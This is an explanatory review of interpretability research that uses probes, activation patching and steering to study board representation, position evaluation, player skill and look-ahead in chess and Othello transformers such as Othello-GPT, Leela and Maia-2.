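# Probing chess and Othello transformers for position evaluation, player skill and look-ahead

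## What are these networks, and what can a probe tell us about them?

Chess and Othello are two-player board games in which both players see the whole position and chance plays no part. Researchers use them to study what neural networks compute internally because a program can determine exactly what stands on each square and which moves are legal, and a strong chess engine can estimate who is winning. The networks are transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens, represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information between tokens through a mechanism called attention, then updates each token's vector separately. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and it uses the last of them to compute a prediction, such as a probability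 for each possible move.

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property, such as the piece on a square, from a network's activations. Researchers have built probes for the board, how good a position is, the strength of the players, and moves that nobody has played yet. Probes for future moves bear on the long-running question of whether a game-playing network that picks a strong move calculates what follows or only recognises patterns that usually go with strong moves. How much a probe can help answer this depends on the network's input and training target, which vary a good deal between networks.

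### The networks and their training targets

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the mover's own, and trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four centre squares start occupied). After each move, the network outputs a probability for each of the 60 squares as the next move, and training raises the probability of the move actually played. The network doesn't receive the board position or the rules. Li and colleagues used about 140,000 games from human championships and a separate synthetic set with 20 million training games of random legal moves.

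Training preserves internal quantities that lower the prediction error. When the games are random, the best a network can do is spread its probability over the legal moves. Which moves are legal depends on the colours of the discs, so keeping a record of the board helps the network predict. An estimate of who is winning doesn't help, because the moves in these synthetic games were chosen at random rather than to win.

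*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) applies the approach to chess, using 16 million real games from the public website Lichess. Its networks, with 8 and 16 layers, take a game as text ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3") and predict the next character. Information about which moves are legal reduces the prediction error, and so does information about which are good, because human players mostly avoid giving pieces away. Strong and weak players also choose differently in the same position, so an estimate of the players' strength should reduce the error further, but the network would have to infer it from the moves alone. Othello-GPT and Karvonen's networks are both transcript-trained models, since the list of moves is their only input.

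Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, and the network guides it towards promising branches and evaluates the positions at their ends. The network has two output parts, a policy head that gives each move a probability and a value head that predicts the game's result. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), the policy head learns to match the share of the search's visits that each move received, and the value head learns to match the final outcome. The policy target therefore summarises a search over many future positions, and the network has to approximate it in a single pass. This gives the network a much more direct incentive to compute the consequences of moves than training on Othello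 transcripts does. The training games come from engines playing themselves, so they don't reflect human skill.

Most of the work on look-ahead concerns one version of Leela's network, T82, which has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied it with the tree search switched off in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. T82 learned from search records produced by an earlier Leela network. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and its input states which piece, if any, is on each square. The original T82 also took past positions as input, but Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to use only the current board, without losing performance according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). Leela has since adopted larger networks. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) fine-tunes the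 191-million-parameter BT4 network, but the interpretability findings it draws on come from T82.

Maia-2, by contrast, predicts the move a human would play. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained it on 169 million Lichess games. Its input is the current board and both players' rating bands. The ratings follow the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%. A convolutional network turns the board into a set of feature maps, and transformer blocks then treat each map as a token. The two ratings enter the attention step, where they alter which features influence the prediction. When players in a given band usually blunder in a position, the blunder is the correct prediction. Maia-2 therefore benefits from representing both a threat on the board and how likely a player of that strength is to miss it. Besides policy and value heads, it has an auxiliary head trained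 to output the legal moves, the piece the human moved and whether the move gives check.

Another route to strong play runs through direct imitation of an engine. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances after every legal move, with 50 milliseconds for each. They then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters on these labels. The input is a standard text description of the position, 77 tokens long. They compared three targets:

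- the value of a move in a given position, as one of 128 bins between 0% and 100%;
- the value of the position itself, in the same bins;
- Stockfish's preferred move.

Ruoss and colleagues call the resulting players searchless, and a single pass through the network involves no explicit search tree. With the position-value version, however, a program outside the network looks one move ahead. It feeds the network the position after each legal move and picks the move whose resulting position is worst for the opponent. Stockfish produces its labels by searching, so these transformers, like Leela, have to compress the results of search into a fixed number of layers.

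(Ruoss and colleagues describe T82 as a convolutional network. Its developers had not yet published the design when they wrote, and Jenner and colleagues, who worked on its internals, describe a transformer.)

Input format and training target can vary independently. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses the same architecture, with one token per square, in the Leela engine and in Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2. Differences between findings in Leela and Maia-2 could therefore come from the training target, the input format, or both.

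### The residual stream and the linear probe

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Each vector has 512 numbers in Karvonen's models, where a token is a character, and 768 in Leela, where a token is a square.

A model's tokens determine which vectors a researcher can probe. In a transcript-trained model, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, and the prediction comes from the vector at the latest token, so a probe for the whole board takes that one vector as input. In Leela, information flows between squares in both directions, and Jenner and colleagues found that a square's vector mostly holds information about that square, or about moves that involve it. Maia-2's tokens are feature maps, so it has no vector for any particular square. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao,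 Eilender and colleagues (2026) average over Maia-2's tokens before applying a probe.

A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wx)

where x is the activation vector and W is a matrix with one row for each possible answer. Multiplying a row by x gives a score z for that answer. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

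Karvonen's board probes classify a square as blank or as one of six piece types in either colour. That makes 13 classes, so each probe has 13 × 512 = 6,656 weights. He trained a separate probe for every square and every layer on 10,000 games and tested them on 10,000 others, none of which were in the network's training set. Training a probe changes only W and leaves the network's weights fixed. Comparing probes across layers shows at which layer a property becomes decodable. When the property is a number, such as a rating, the probe is a linear regression with no softmax.

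Each row of W is also a direction in the space of activations, and the score for "white rook" measures how far x points along the white-rook direction. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, so the network must do most of the work of deriving a complicated property before the probe receives the vector. Other probes can perform more complex computations. Li and colleagues also used probes with a hidden layer between input and output, and Jenner and colleagues used a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of squares from their two vectors.

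All of these methods detect only properties that someone has labels for. If a network uses a concept that no chess player has named, probes for named concepts will not find it. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) therefore extracts features from BT4 without predefined labels.

### Why accuracy needs controls

A probe has to at least beat the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A chess board has at most 32 pieces on its 64 squares, so always answering "blank" is right for at least half of them. A probe that names the contents of 75% of the squares correctly is therefore at most 25 percentage points better than that constant answer. In Li and colleagues' Othello data, always answering "empty" is right for about 53% of squares. For an unevenly distributed property, such as whether a queen is under attack,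 the majority-class rate can be far above 50%.

A stricter control applies the same kind of probe to a network with the same architecture and random weights. This network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input, so a probe can recover some of that input. Karvonen's board probes reach about 75% accuracy on randomly initialised networks, so only a trained network's accuracy above that level is evidence of learning.

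Researchers can also train the probe on the raw input instead of the network's activations, or work out mathematically how well such a probe could do. In Othello a disc never leaves its square, so whether a square is occupied depends only on whether its token has appeared in the move list, which a linear function of the input can express. Li and colleagues therefore also trained their probes to predict the disc's colour, which depends on the whole order of play. Similarly, material balance in chess, the usual count of one point for a pawn, three for a knight and so on, is a weighted sum over the piece markers in Leela's input. A linear probe for "who is ahead" could therefore do fairly well on the input alone. Training labels raise a related problem, since a network will naturally represent what its designers trained it to output.

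| Network | Available from the input or the training labels | Requires further computation |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Which squares hold a disc | The colour of each disc |
| Karvonen's chess models | The moves so far | The piece on each square; the players' strength |
| Leela | The piece on each square; material; the game's result | Later moves in the best line |
| Maia-2 | The piece on each square; both ratings; the legal moves | Threats and tactical patterns |
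| Ruoss and colleagues' transformers | The piece on each square; Stockfish's evaluation or move | Any later moves that justify it |

None of these checks rules out a probe that learns the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observed that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task at all, as long as the activations preserve the input. Their test case was language. Probes had to name the part of speech of each word from the activations of a language model called ELMo. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels, and a probe can only memorise them. They defined

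selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising words. Bilinear probes, tested on a different grammatical task, scored 89.0% against 82.4% on the control. This gap grew from 6.6 points to 16.7 when Hewitt and Liang randomly zeroed parts of the probe's input during training. Low selectivity leaves open, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it, whether the probe relied on spurious features, but it does not prove that the network lacks the property.

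Chess positions seldom recur after the opening, so the random labels have to be attached to something that does. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models that reason in steps. One of its controls gives all states at the same step a single random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting the step. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same step, so that knowing the step is no longer enough. The natural counterpart to the step in chess is the move number. Positions tend to become more lopsided as a game goes on, so a probe for the evaluation could do better just by detecting how long the game has lasted.

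Control tasks rely on the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. The experiments in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) cast doubt on this. A probe that was the most selective by other tests still reached 74.48% on a random part-of-speech task, which would have made it the least selective by Hewitt and Liang's measure. It seems safest to treat selectivity as one check among several.

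### From decodable to used

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. For example, linear probes on Li and colleagues' randomly initialised Othello network identified about 73% of squares correctly, yet an untrained network's top move was illegal 93% of the time. A trained network can also carry information that its later layers ignore or use only for some other output. Researchers therefore change the activations and measure how the prediction changes.

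In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on a "clean" position and a "corrupted" one that differs in a small detail, such as one extra pawn. The researcher then reruns the clean position, replaces a single activation (say, the vector at square h4 after layer 10) with its value from the corrupted run, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the probability of the best move drops sharply, that activation carried information about the difference between the positions, and the output depended on it. The choice of corrupted position matters because two very different positions produce different activations nearly everywhere, and patching then reveals little about any particular mechanism.

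Ablation is a cruder method that sets an activation or an attention weight to zero. In Leela, each attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between tokens, has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. A researcher can zero just one of them to stop that head from moving information from one square to another. The network may rarely produce a zero in normal operation, so the resulting damage proves little unless it is compared with the damage from zeroing other weights.

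Steering adds something instead of removing it. Karvonen writes the operation as

x′ = x + αp

where x is the activation, p a direction and α the strength of the push. The direction can come from a probe, for instance the "high skill" weights minus the "low skill" weights, or from subtracting the average activation in weak players' games from the average in strong players' games. The researcher predicts in advance how behaviour should change, and tests whether it does. Too large an α wrecks the output whatever the direction, and Karvonen's models then produce illegal moves and random characters. A random direction of the same strength is the obvious control. Li and colleagues used a relative of this method on Othello-GPT, in which they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe reported a different board.

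Most of the patching and ablation results for Leela come in log odds. If the network gives a move probability p, the log odds are ln(p/(1−p)). A move at 50% has log odds of ln(1) = 0. When Jenner and colleagues patched one particular square in layer 10, the log odds of the correct move fell by 1.88 on average. Starting from 50%, that gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(1.88)) ≈ 1 / 7.55 ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. The same fall takes a move from 90% to 58%, and from 99% only to 94%. In every case it divides the odds by about 6.6. The unit suits the way the policy head works. The head gives each move a raw score and applies a softmax, so if an intervention lowers one move's score by 1.88 and leaves the others alone, its log odds drop by exactly 1.88 wherever it started. But an average fall of 1.88 does not mean that the typical move loses 37 percentage points. A network that was nearly certain can lose that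 much and still play the same move.

### Heuristics, look-ahead and search

A heuristic is a rule that maps features of the current position to a move or an evaluation without representing what follows. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn that forks are usually good and recognise them by their geometry, without representing the capture that comes next. Look-ahead means choosing the current move using internal representations of later moves, along at least one line of play. Search also compares several lines and chooses between them by their outcomes. Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela uses look-ahead in tactically complex positions, and they state that they did not test for search in this sense. All three terms here describe computation within one pass through the network. The tree search that Leela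 runs as a complete engine is a separate program.

A puzzle from the same work shows what each account predicts. White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the 3rd move of this line, counting each player's action as one move. The line is called the principal variation because it is the best play for both sides. If a heuristic picks the knight move, a probe may still predict the rook move better than chance, because features such as an exposed king correlate with both moves. Changing the activations at h4 should then affect the network's choice only to the extent that the heuristic uses the current position at or around h4. If the network looks ahead, a probe should recover the rook move far better from the trained network than from the raw input or a random network, and corrupting the activations that represent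 the rook move should reduce the probability of the knight move more than similar corruption elsewhere does. If the network searches, a probe should also recover moves from lines the network rejects and some estimate of each line's outcome, and changing the estimate for one line should shift the choice to another. Heuristics and look-ahead are harder to tell apart than look-ahead and search, because a heuristic can depend on many squares at once, including h4.

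## Does a network trained on move lists keep track of the board?

Estimating who is winning and planning moves both depend on where the pieces are. Models trained on move lists, such as Othello-GPT, have to compute the pieces' positions from the moves before they can compute anything more advanced.

A network trained on move lists could in principle play legal moves by memorising games. Li and colleagues tested this by training a copy of Othello-GPT on 20 million random games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, so a quarter of all possible games were missing from the training data. The copy's top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the ordinary network, so memorised sequences can't account for its play.

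### Othello-GPT's board and the choice of labels

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% on a randomly initialised network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at layer 7, against 26.2% for the same kind of probe on the random network. Because adding the hidden layer barely helped on the random network, most of the improvement must come from something the trained network computes. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board non-linearly.

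In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes had done poorly on the same network because of how the discs were labelled. With squares labelled black, white or empty, linear probes reached only 75.0% accuracy, while probes with a hidden layer reached 98.7%. When they instead labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

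A little algebra shows how such a small change can matter so much. Let s be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when s × t = +1. Suppose the network stores s and t along separate directions. A linear probe for "black" can then only compute a score of the form

as + bt + c

This score must be positive when s and t are both +1 and when both are −1. Adding those two inequalities gives 2c > 0. The score must be negative when s and t differ, and adding the inequalities for those two cases gives 2c < 0. No weights satisfy both conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product s × t, which is why it succeeded on the original labels.

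The linear probes' accuracy on the original labels fits this account. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that detected which squares were occupied but assigned disc colours at random would get 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% right, close to the linear probes' accuracy.

A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers trained it on the wrong variable. "Black" and "mine" contain the same information once the turn is known, but only "mine" is linearly decodable. Researchers probing for evaluations and future moves face the same risk, because they also have to choose between White's perspective and that of the player to move. Describing discs relative to the player to move suits Othello because the rule for trapping discs is the same for both players, so a network that does this needs only one set of detectors for legal moves. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend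 only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

The result extends beyond the original network. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on Othello variants with altered rules. Linear probes that classify squares as mine, yours or empty worked on those networks too, though less well when one network had learned several variants. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and report that all of them learn the board's layout. Their main evidence is that different models develop very similar features, which researchers can align without labelled examples. This makes it less likely that the board representation is a quirk of one architecture. But similar features could also reflect the moves the models share, so the alignment is weaker evidence than a direct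 probe that the models track each disc's colour.

### What happens when researchers edit the board

To find out whether Othello-GPT uses this board, Li and colleagues gradually adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, without changing the list of moves. They then took the network's N most probable moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the new board, and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing. The edit reduced the average number of errors, judged against the new board, from 2.68 to 0.12. It also reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06 on a second set of 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, for which the network can't have memorised the right answers.

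The edit worked best when it started at layer 4 and was repeated after every later layer. After a single edit, the next layer partly restored the old colour, presumably because the original moves were still available to it.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradual adjustment with one vector addition per layer. They turned an opposing disc into the player's own by pushing the residual stream along the probe's "mine" direction, which left 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left 0.02 errors, against 2.73. The probe had never been trained to change moves, so these interventions are good evidence that the network itself uses the directions the probe found.

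Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested whether the network has a second linear record of the board. They removed the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 (counting from 0) and trained a new linear probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three labels, so the network has no second linear record, at least at that layer.

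The network probably also uses shortcuts alongside the board. From about the 30th move, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes first got the whole board right. Simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be legal. The board still matters at this stage, since edits to late positions left an average of only 0.112 errors.

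Othello-GPT's predictions are also worst in late positions. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the probability it assigns to illegal moves rises over the game, to 7.1% at move 58. The 0.01% error rate is much lower because it counts only the network's first choice.

### The board in Karvonen's chess models

For chess, Karvonen adopted the mine/yours labels and trained one set of probes on positions where White is to move and another on positions where Black is. The best probe on the 16-layer model correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, against 74.7% on a random network. On the 8-layer model the figures were 99.1% and 75.0%.

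Blank squares inflate the random network's score, and the gap between random and trained networks is wider for individual pieces. Karvonen reports F1 scores, which combine the share of pieces a probe finds with the share of its predictions that are correct. A perfect probe scores 1. For knights, the random networks scored about 0.5 and the trained ones about 0.99.

Probe accuracy peaked at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller model and at layer 12 of 16 in the larger one. The larger model took twice as many layers to compute a slightly more accurate board, although one might have expected it to finish by layer 6 and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

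Karvonen then edited the models' activations to delete pieces. In one example, the model would have moved a white pawn from c2 to c3. He subtracted the "my pawn" direction for c2 from the residual stream, left the game text unchanged, and sampled five new moves. A move counted as a success if it was legal on a board without the deleted piece. Over 5,000 positions, the edit raised the share of successful moves from 40.5% to 92.0% in the 16-layer model and from 41.0% to 90.4% in the 8-layer model.

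The unedited model scores low mostly because it moves the piece that Karvonen removed from the board, so an edit that merely discouraged moves by that piece would also score well. Checking moves against the original board is a better test. After the edit, 14.6% of the 16-layer model's moves were illegal on the original board, up from 0.1%, which Karvonen attributes to the model moving other pieces onto the deleted piece's square. Only 8.0% were illegal on the altered board. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore legal only with the piece gone, so the edit did more than discourage moves by that piece.

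In the c2 example, the edit also made the probe's picture of the other pawns less distinct. Karvonen could reach about 98% legal moves by choosing the best edit strength for each position separately, which suggests that part of the remaining error comes from edits that are too strong or too weak. Side effects like the one on the other pawns matter for later experiments on skill and future moves, because an edit aimed at one property can damage the model's representation of the board, which everything else depends on.

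*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* reports much less favourable results for chess models. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models on random, human and engine games, and had a program play against each one. At every turn, the program chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. None of the models reliably replied with legal moves, although those trained on the largest datasets had chosen legal moves more than 99.7% of the time on ordinary test games.

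Balogh and Jelasity also argue that the board their probes recover plays little part in the models' predictions. In one attack, the program chose moves to make the board probe as inaccurate as possible. This was sometimes less effective at forcing illegal moves than letting the model choose the program's moves. When the attack did force an illegal move from the standard model trained on 16 million Lichess games, the move was also illegal on the probe's board 81% of the time.

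But Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, and Karvonen's single-layer edits suggest that this is too late. In his 8-layer model, 41.0% of moves were legal without any edit. An edit at the best middle layer raised this to 85.5%, while an edit after the last layer raised it only to 42.5%. By then the model has largely computed its move, and the board representation may be left over from earlier layers. The two sets of results are compatible if chess models use their board representation in the middle layers, but imperfectly. The attacks reveal this imperfect use, which near-perfect probe accuracy on ordinary games would not.

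### How Othello-GPT computes its board

Othello-GPT can't update the board after every move, as a person following the game would, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. Which discs a move flips depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, and those depend on earlier flips. If the board for one move is finished in a given layer, the computation for the next move can use it only in later layers, so each update would need at least one more layer.

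Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the network relies on many local rules. They traced one rule to a single neuron, a unit in the part of a layer that updates each token's vector separately. The neuron fires when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the representations of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule applies only to those squares and is sometimes wrong, because the neuron also fires when B4 or C4 should not change. Later layers correct the mistake. The probes' estimates for many squares rise and fall across the first few layers, as expected if many fallible rules are being added together.

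The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal. In layers 4 to 6, Lin and colleagues found neurons that detect 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. Each of these neurons detects patterns that make one particular move legal. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because a corner, for instance, can't be legal in the first few moves.

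Singh and colleagues automated the search by training a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the squares, to predict how strongly each neuron responds. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a tree at most four questions deep accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's response. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they deleted the neurons.

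They also tested individual patterns by deleting, for each square, the neurons for one pattern that makes a move there legal. They then compared positions containing that pattern with control positions, where a different pattern made the same move legal. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the target positions and 0.76% of the controls. The neurons thus have the specific effect that the trees predict. But the probability didn't fall that far in most target positions, so other parts of the network must contribute. Singh and colleagues point to *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), which describes mechanisms for flipping discs that work across the whole board and don't reduce to local rules.

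Lin and colleagues present the "bag of heuristics" as their best guess and say they can't rule out a single compact algorithm. Commenters on the post questioned whether the two are really alternatives. A simple program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. A network that performs all of them at once may look like a collection of unrelated rules, even though a short description could generate them. The rule for A4 is narrow, which is some evidence against this, but eight layers may be too few for a more orderly method.

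Lin and colleagues' heuristics convert moves into a board and a board into legal moves. They aren't rules for choosing a good move, which is the sense of "heuristic" that matters for look-ahead. The edits to Othello-GPT show that a network can depend on a representation even when it assembles that representation from crude local rules. Finding pattern detectors inside a network therefore doesn't settle whether it represents future moves. This matters for the dispute over patterns in Leela, discussed later.

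### Why the training games matter

Othello-GPT's training games consist of random legal moves, so representing value, skill or plans would not help it predict the next move. The absence of plans in this network would therefore not be evidence that transformers cannot learn to plan.

Games between players who are trying to win are different. As a simplification, suppose that the next move depends only on the board and on the player's strength r. The best prediction is then

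P(move | game so far) = Σᵣ P(r | game so far) × P(move | board, r)

Estimating the player's strength helps with the first factor, and Karvonen's models do learn to estimate it. Anything that helps predict which moves a player of that strength will find attractive helps with the second. That includes the value of the resulting position and, since players choose moves partly for what comes next, the likely continuation. Training therefore favors representing these things, though the network may learn simpler substitutes.

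Li and colleagues compared two Othello networks, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. They edited the squares one at a time and recorded how much each edit lowered the probability of the network's chosen move. In the network trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were those whose discs made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares also mattered, as they would to a player with strategic aims.

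The championship network represented the board less accurately, however. Its best probe got 9.4% of squares wrong, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games, and its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues in which a championship-trained network accepted a move after one sequence and rejected it after another that led to the same board. Competitive games may make the rules harder to learn, since a move that never appears could be illegal or just bad. But the championship set was also more than a hundred times smaller than the random one. Karvonen suspected that size was the main problem, and the network he trained on 16 million human chess games did represent the board accurately.

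That accuracy still depends on the kind of position. Balogh and Jelasity's strongest attack made their standard Lichess model play an illegal move in about 39% of games that began with ten moves from its training data. The rate was 67% after 20 random opening moves and 86% after 60. Training on random games didn't solve the problem. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against the corresponding model trained on 10 million random games.

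## Do a network's activations contain an evaluation of the position?

An evaluation, or value, is a number that estimates who is winning. How informative it is to find one in a network's activations depends on what the network was trained to output. Ruoss and colleagues trained their transformers to output an evaluation, so the last layer is certain to contain one. Leela's value head and policy head take their input from the same layers. Those layers have to supply the value head with an evaluation, but the policy head doesn't necessarily use it. Karvonen's chess models are trained only to predict the next character, so they would contain an evaluation only if it helped them predict human moves. Finding one there would be much more informative.

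### From centipawns to winning chances

Chess engines traditionally express evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means that an advantage is worth about one extra pawn. Lichess converts centipawns (cp) into winning chances (WR) with a curve based on real games:

WR = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × cp))

A level position gives 50%. A score of +100 gives 1/(1 + 0.69), or about 59%. A score of +300, roughly an extra knight, gives 75%, and +900, roughly an extra queen, gives 96%. Rearranging the formula gives

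ln(WR / (1 − WR)) = 0.00368 × cp

so on this curve centipawns are log odds in a different unit, and each extra pawn multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.45.

The choice of unit affects what a probe learns. Going from +900 to +1,400 centipawns is as big a step as going from 0 to +500, but in winning chances the first step is from 96% to 99% and the second is from 50% to 86%. A regression on centipawns therefore puts a lot of weight on differences between positions that are already won. For forced checkmates, Stockfish reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. Ruoss and colleagues set the winning chances to 100% in all such cases.

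Other curves are possible. A Lichess forum post, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, points out that in Stockfish's documentation a one-pawn advantage means about a 50% chance of winning and almost a 50% chance of a draw. Counting a draw as half a point, that is an expected score of about 75%, compared with Lichess's 59%, probably because human players throw away more of their advantages than engines do. Probe errors in percentage points are therefore comparable between studies only if the studies use the same curve.

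### Networks trained to output an evaluation

Ruoss and colleagues' transformers give a probability to each of 128 ranges of winning chances, and a program averages over the ranges to get a single number. The largest model learned from 15.3 billion pairs of a position and a legal move. It could not have got good results by memorising positions, because nearly every chess game soon reaches a new one. The training set contained about 14.7% of the ordinary test positions, mostly openings, but only 1.33% of the starting positions in the 10,000 test puzzles.

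The puzzles test whether the evaluations are accurate enough to use for choosing moves. To solve a puzzle, a player must find every move of the solution. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among their transformers, Stockfish, Leela and AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind engine that Leela's design builds on.

| Player | Puzzles solved | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer | 95.4% | 2299 |
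| AlphaZero, policy head only | 56.1% | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, value head only | 82.0% | 1992 |
| AlphaZero with tree search | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela, policy head only | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela, value head only | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela with tree search | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 99.8% | 2711 |

The largest transformer also reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs on the site.

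The value heads outperform the policy heads in both engines, but this doesn't show that they contain better information. When the value head plays alone, a program outside the network tries every legal move and the value head scores each resulting position, as in Ruoss and colleagues' position-value version. The value head runs about 30 times per move, and the outside program does the first step of look-ahead. Leela took 117 milliseconds per position this way, compared with 4 milliseconds using the policy head. The largest transformer also runs once for each legal move, but its input is the current position plus the move, so it has to work out the move's effects internally.

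Evaluations seem to be a more useful training target than best moves. Ruoss and colleagues trained three small transformers on 40 million labels each. The two that learned evaluations scored 252 and 264 Elo points higher than the one that learned only Stockfish's preferred move. The researchers suspect this is mainly because a best move carries less information than a value. The external step of look-ahead may also have contributed.

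These results don't show how the transformers arrive at their evaluations. If they calculated lines of play, more layers might allow longer calculations. Ruoss and colleagues raised this possibility and varied depth while holding the number of parameters fixed. Small models solved 79.5% of puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32, so extra depth stopped helping fairly early. But the 4-layer model solved only 40.5%, compared with 54.7% for the 2-layer model, so these comparisons are too noisy to rule out calculation.

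The evaluations also depend on the positions being familiar. In Fischer random chess, where the back-row pieces start shuffled, the 9-million-parameter model's rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539. The rules for moving pieces are almost the same, so a model that relied on a general method of calculating should have lost less strength than one that relied on knowledge of typical positions.

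Chess masters who reviewed the transformer's games found an error in one of them. The transformer favoured capturing a knight with a rook and rated Black as better. Stockfish rated White as better, and the masters agreed. One move later, the transformer also rated White as better. An evaluation that took the best reply into account shouldn't have changed so much after one move, so the network probably missed a short line. This is a single example, but the masters attributed most of the transformer's losses against other programs to one tactical blunder per game.

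A network can evaluate a position correctly without planning how to win it. Because every forced mate has the label 100%, training doesn't favor a mate in three over a mate in five. The network can switch between winning lines from move to move, and it sometimes fails to win. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network's five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this.

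### What probes found in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and its value and policy heads share the same layers. The network is convolutional, so each layer updates a square from the squares around it, without attention. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2021) developed the probing method that much later work on chess concepts follows, including Jiao and colleagues' study of Maia-2.

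McGrath and colleagues took the activations z for a set of positions and fitted a sparse linear regression to a label c, such as an evaluation:

minimise Σᵢ (w · zᵢ + b − cᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each layer of AlphaZero has thousands of activations, so without a penalty the regression could match many labels by coincidence. They repeated the regression for every layer and for many versions of the network saved during training, which showed in which layers and at what point in training each concept became decodable.

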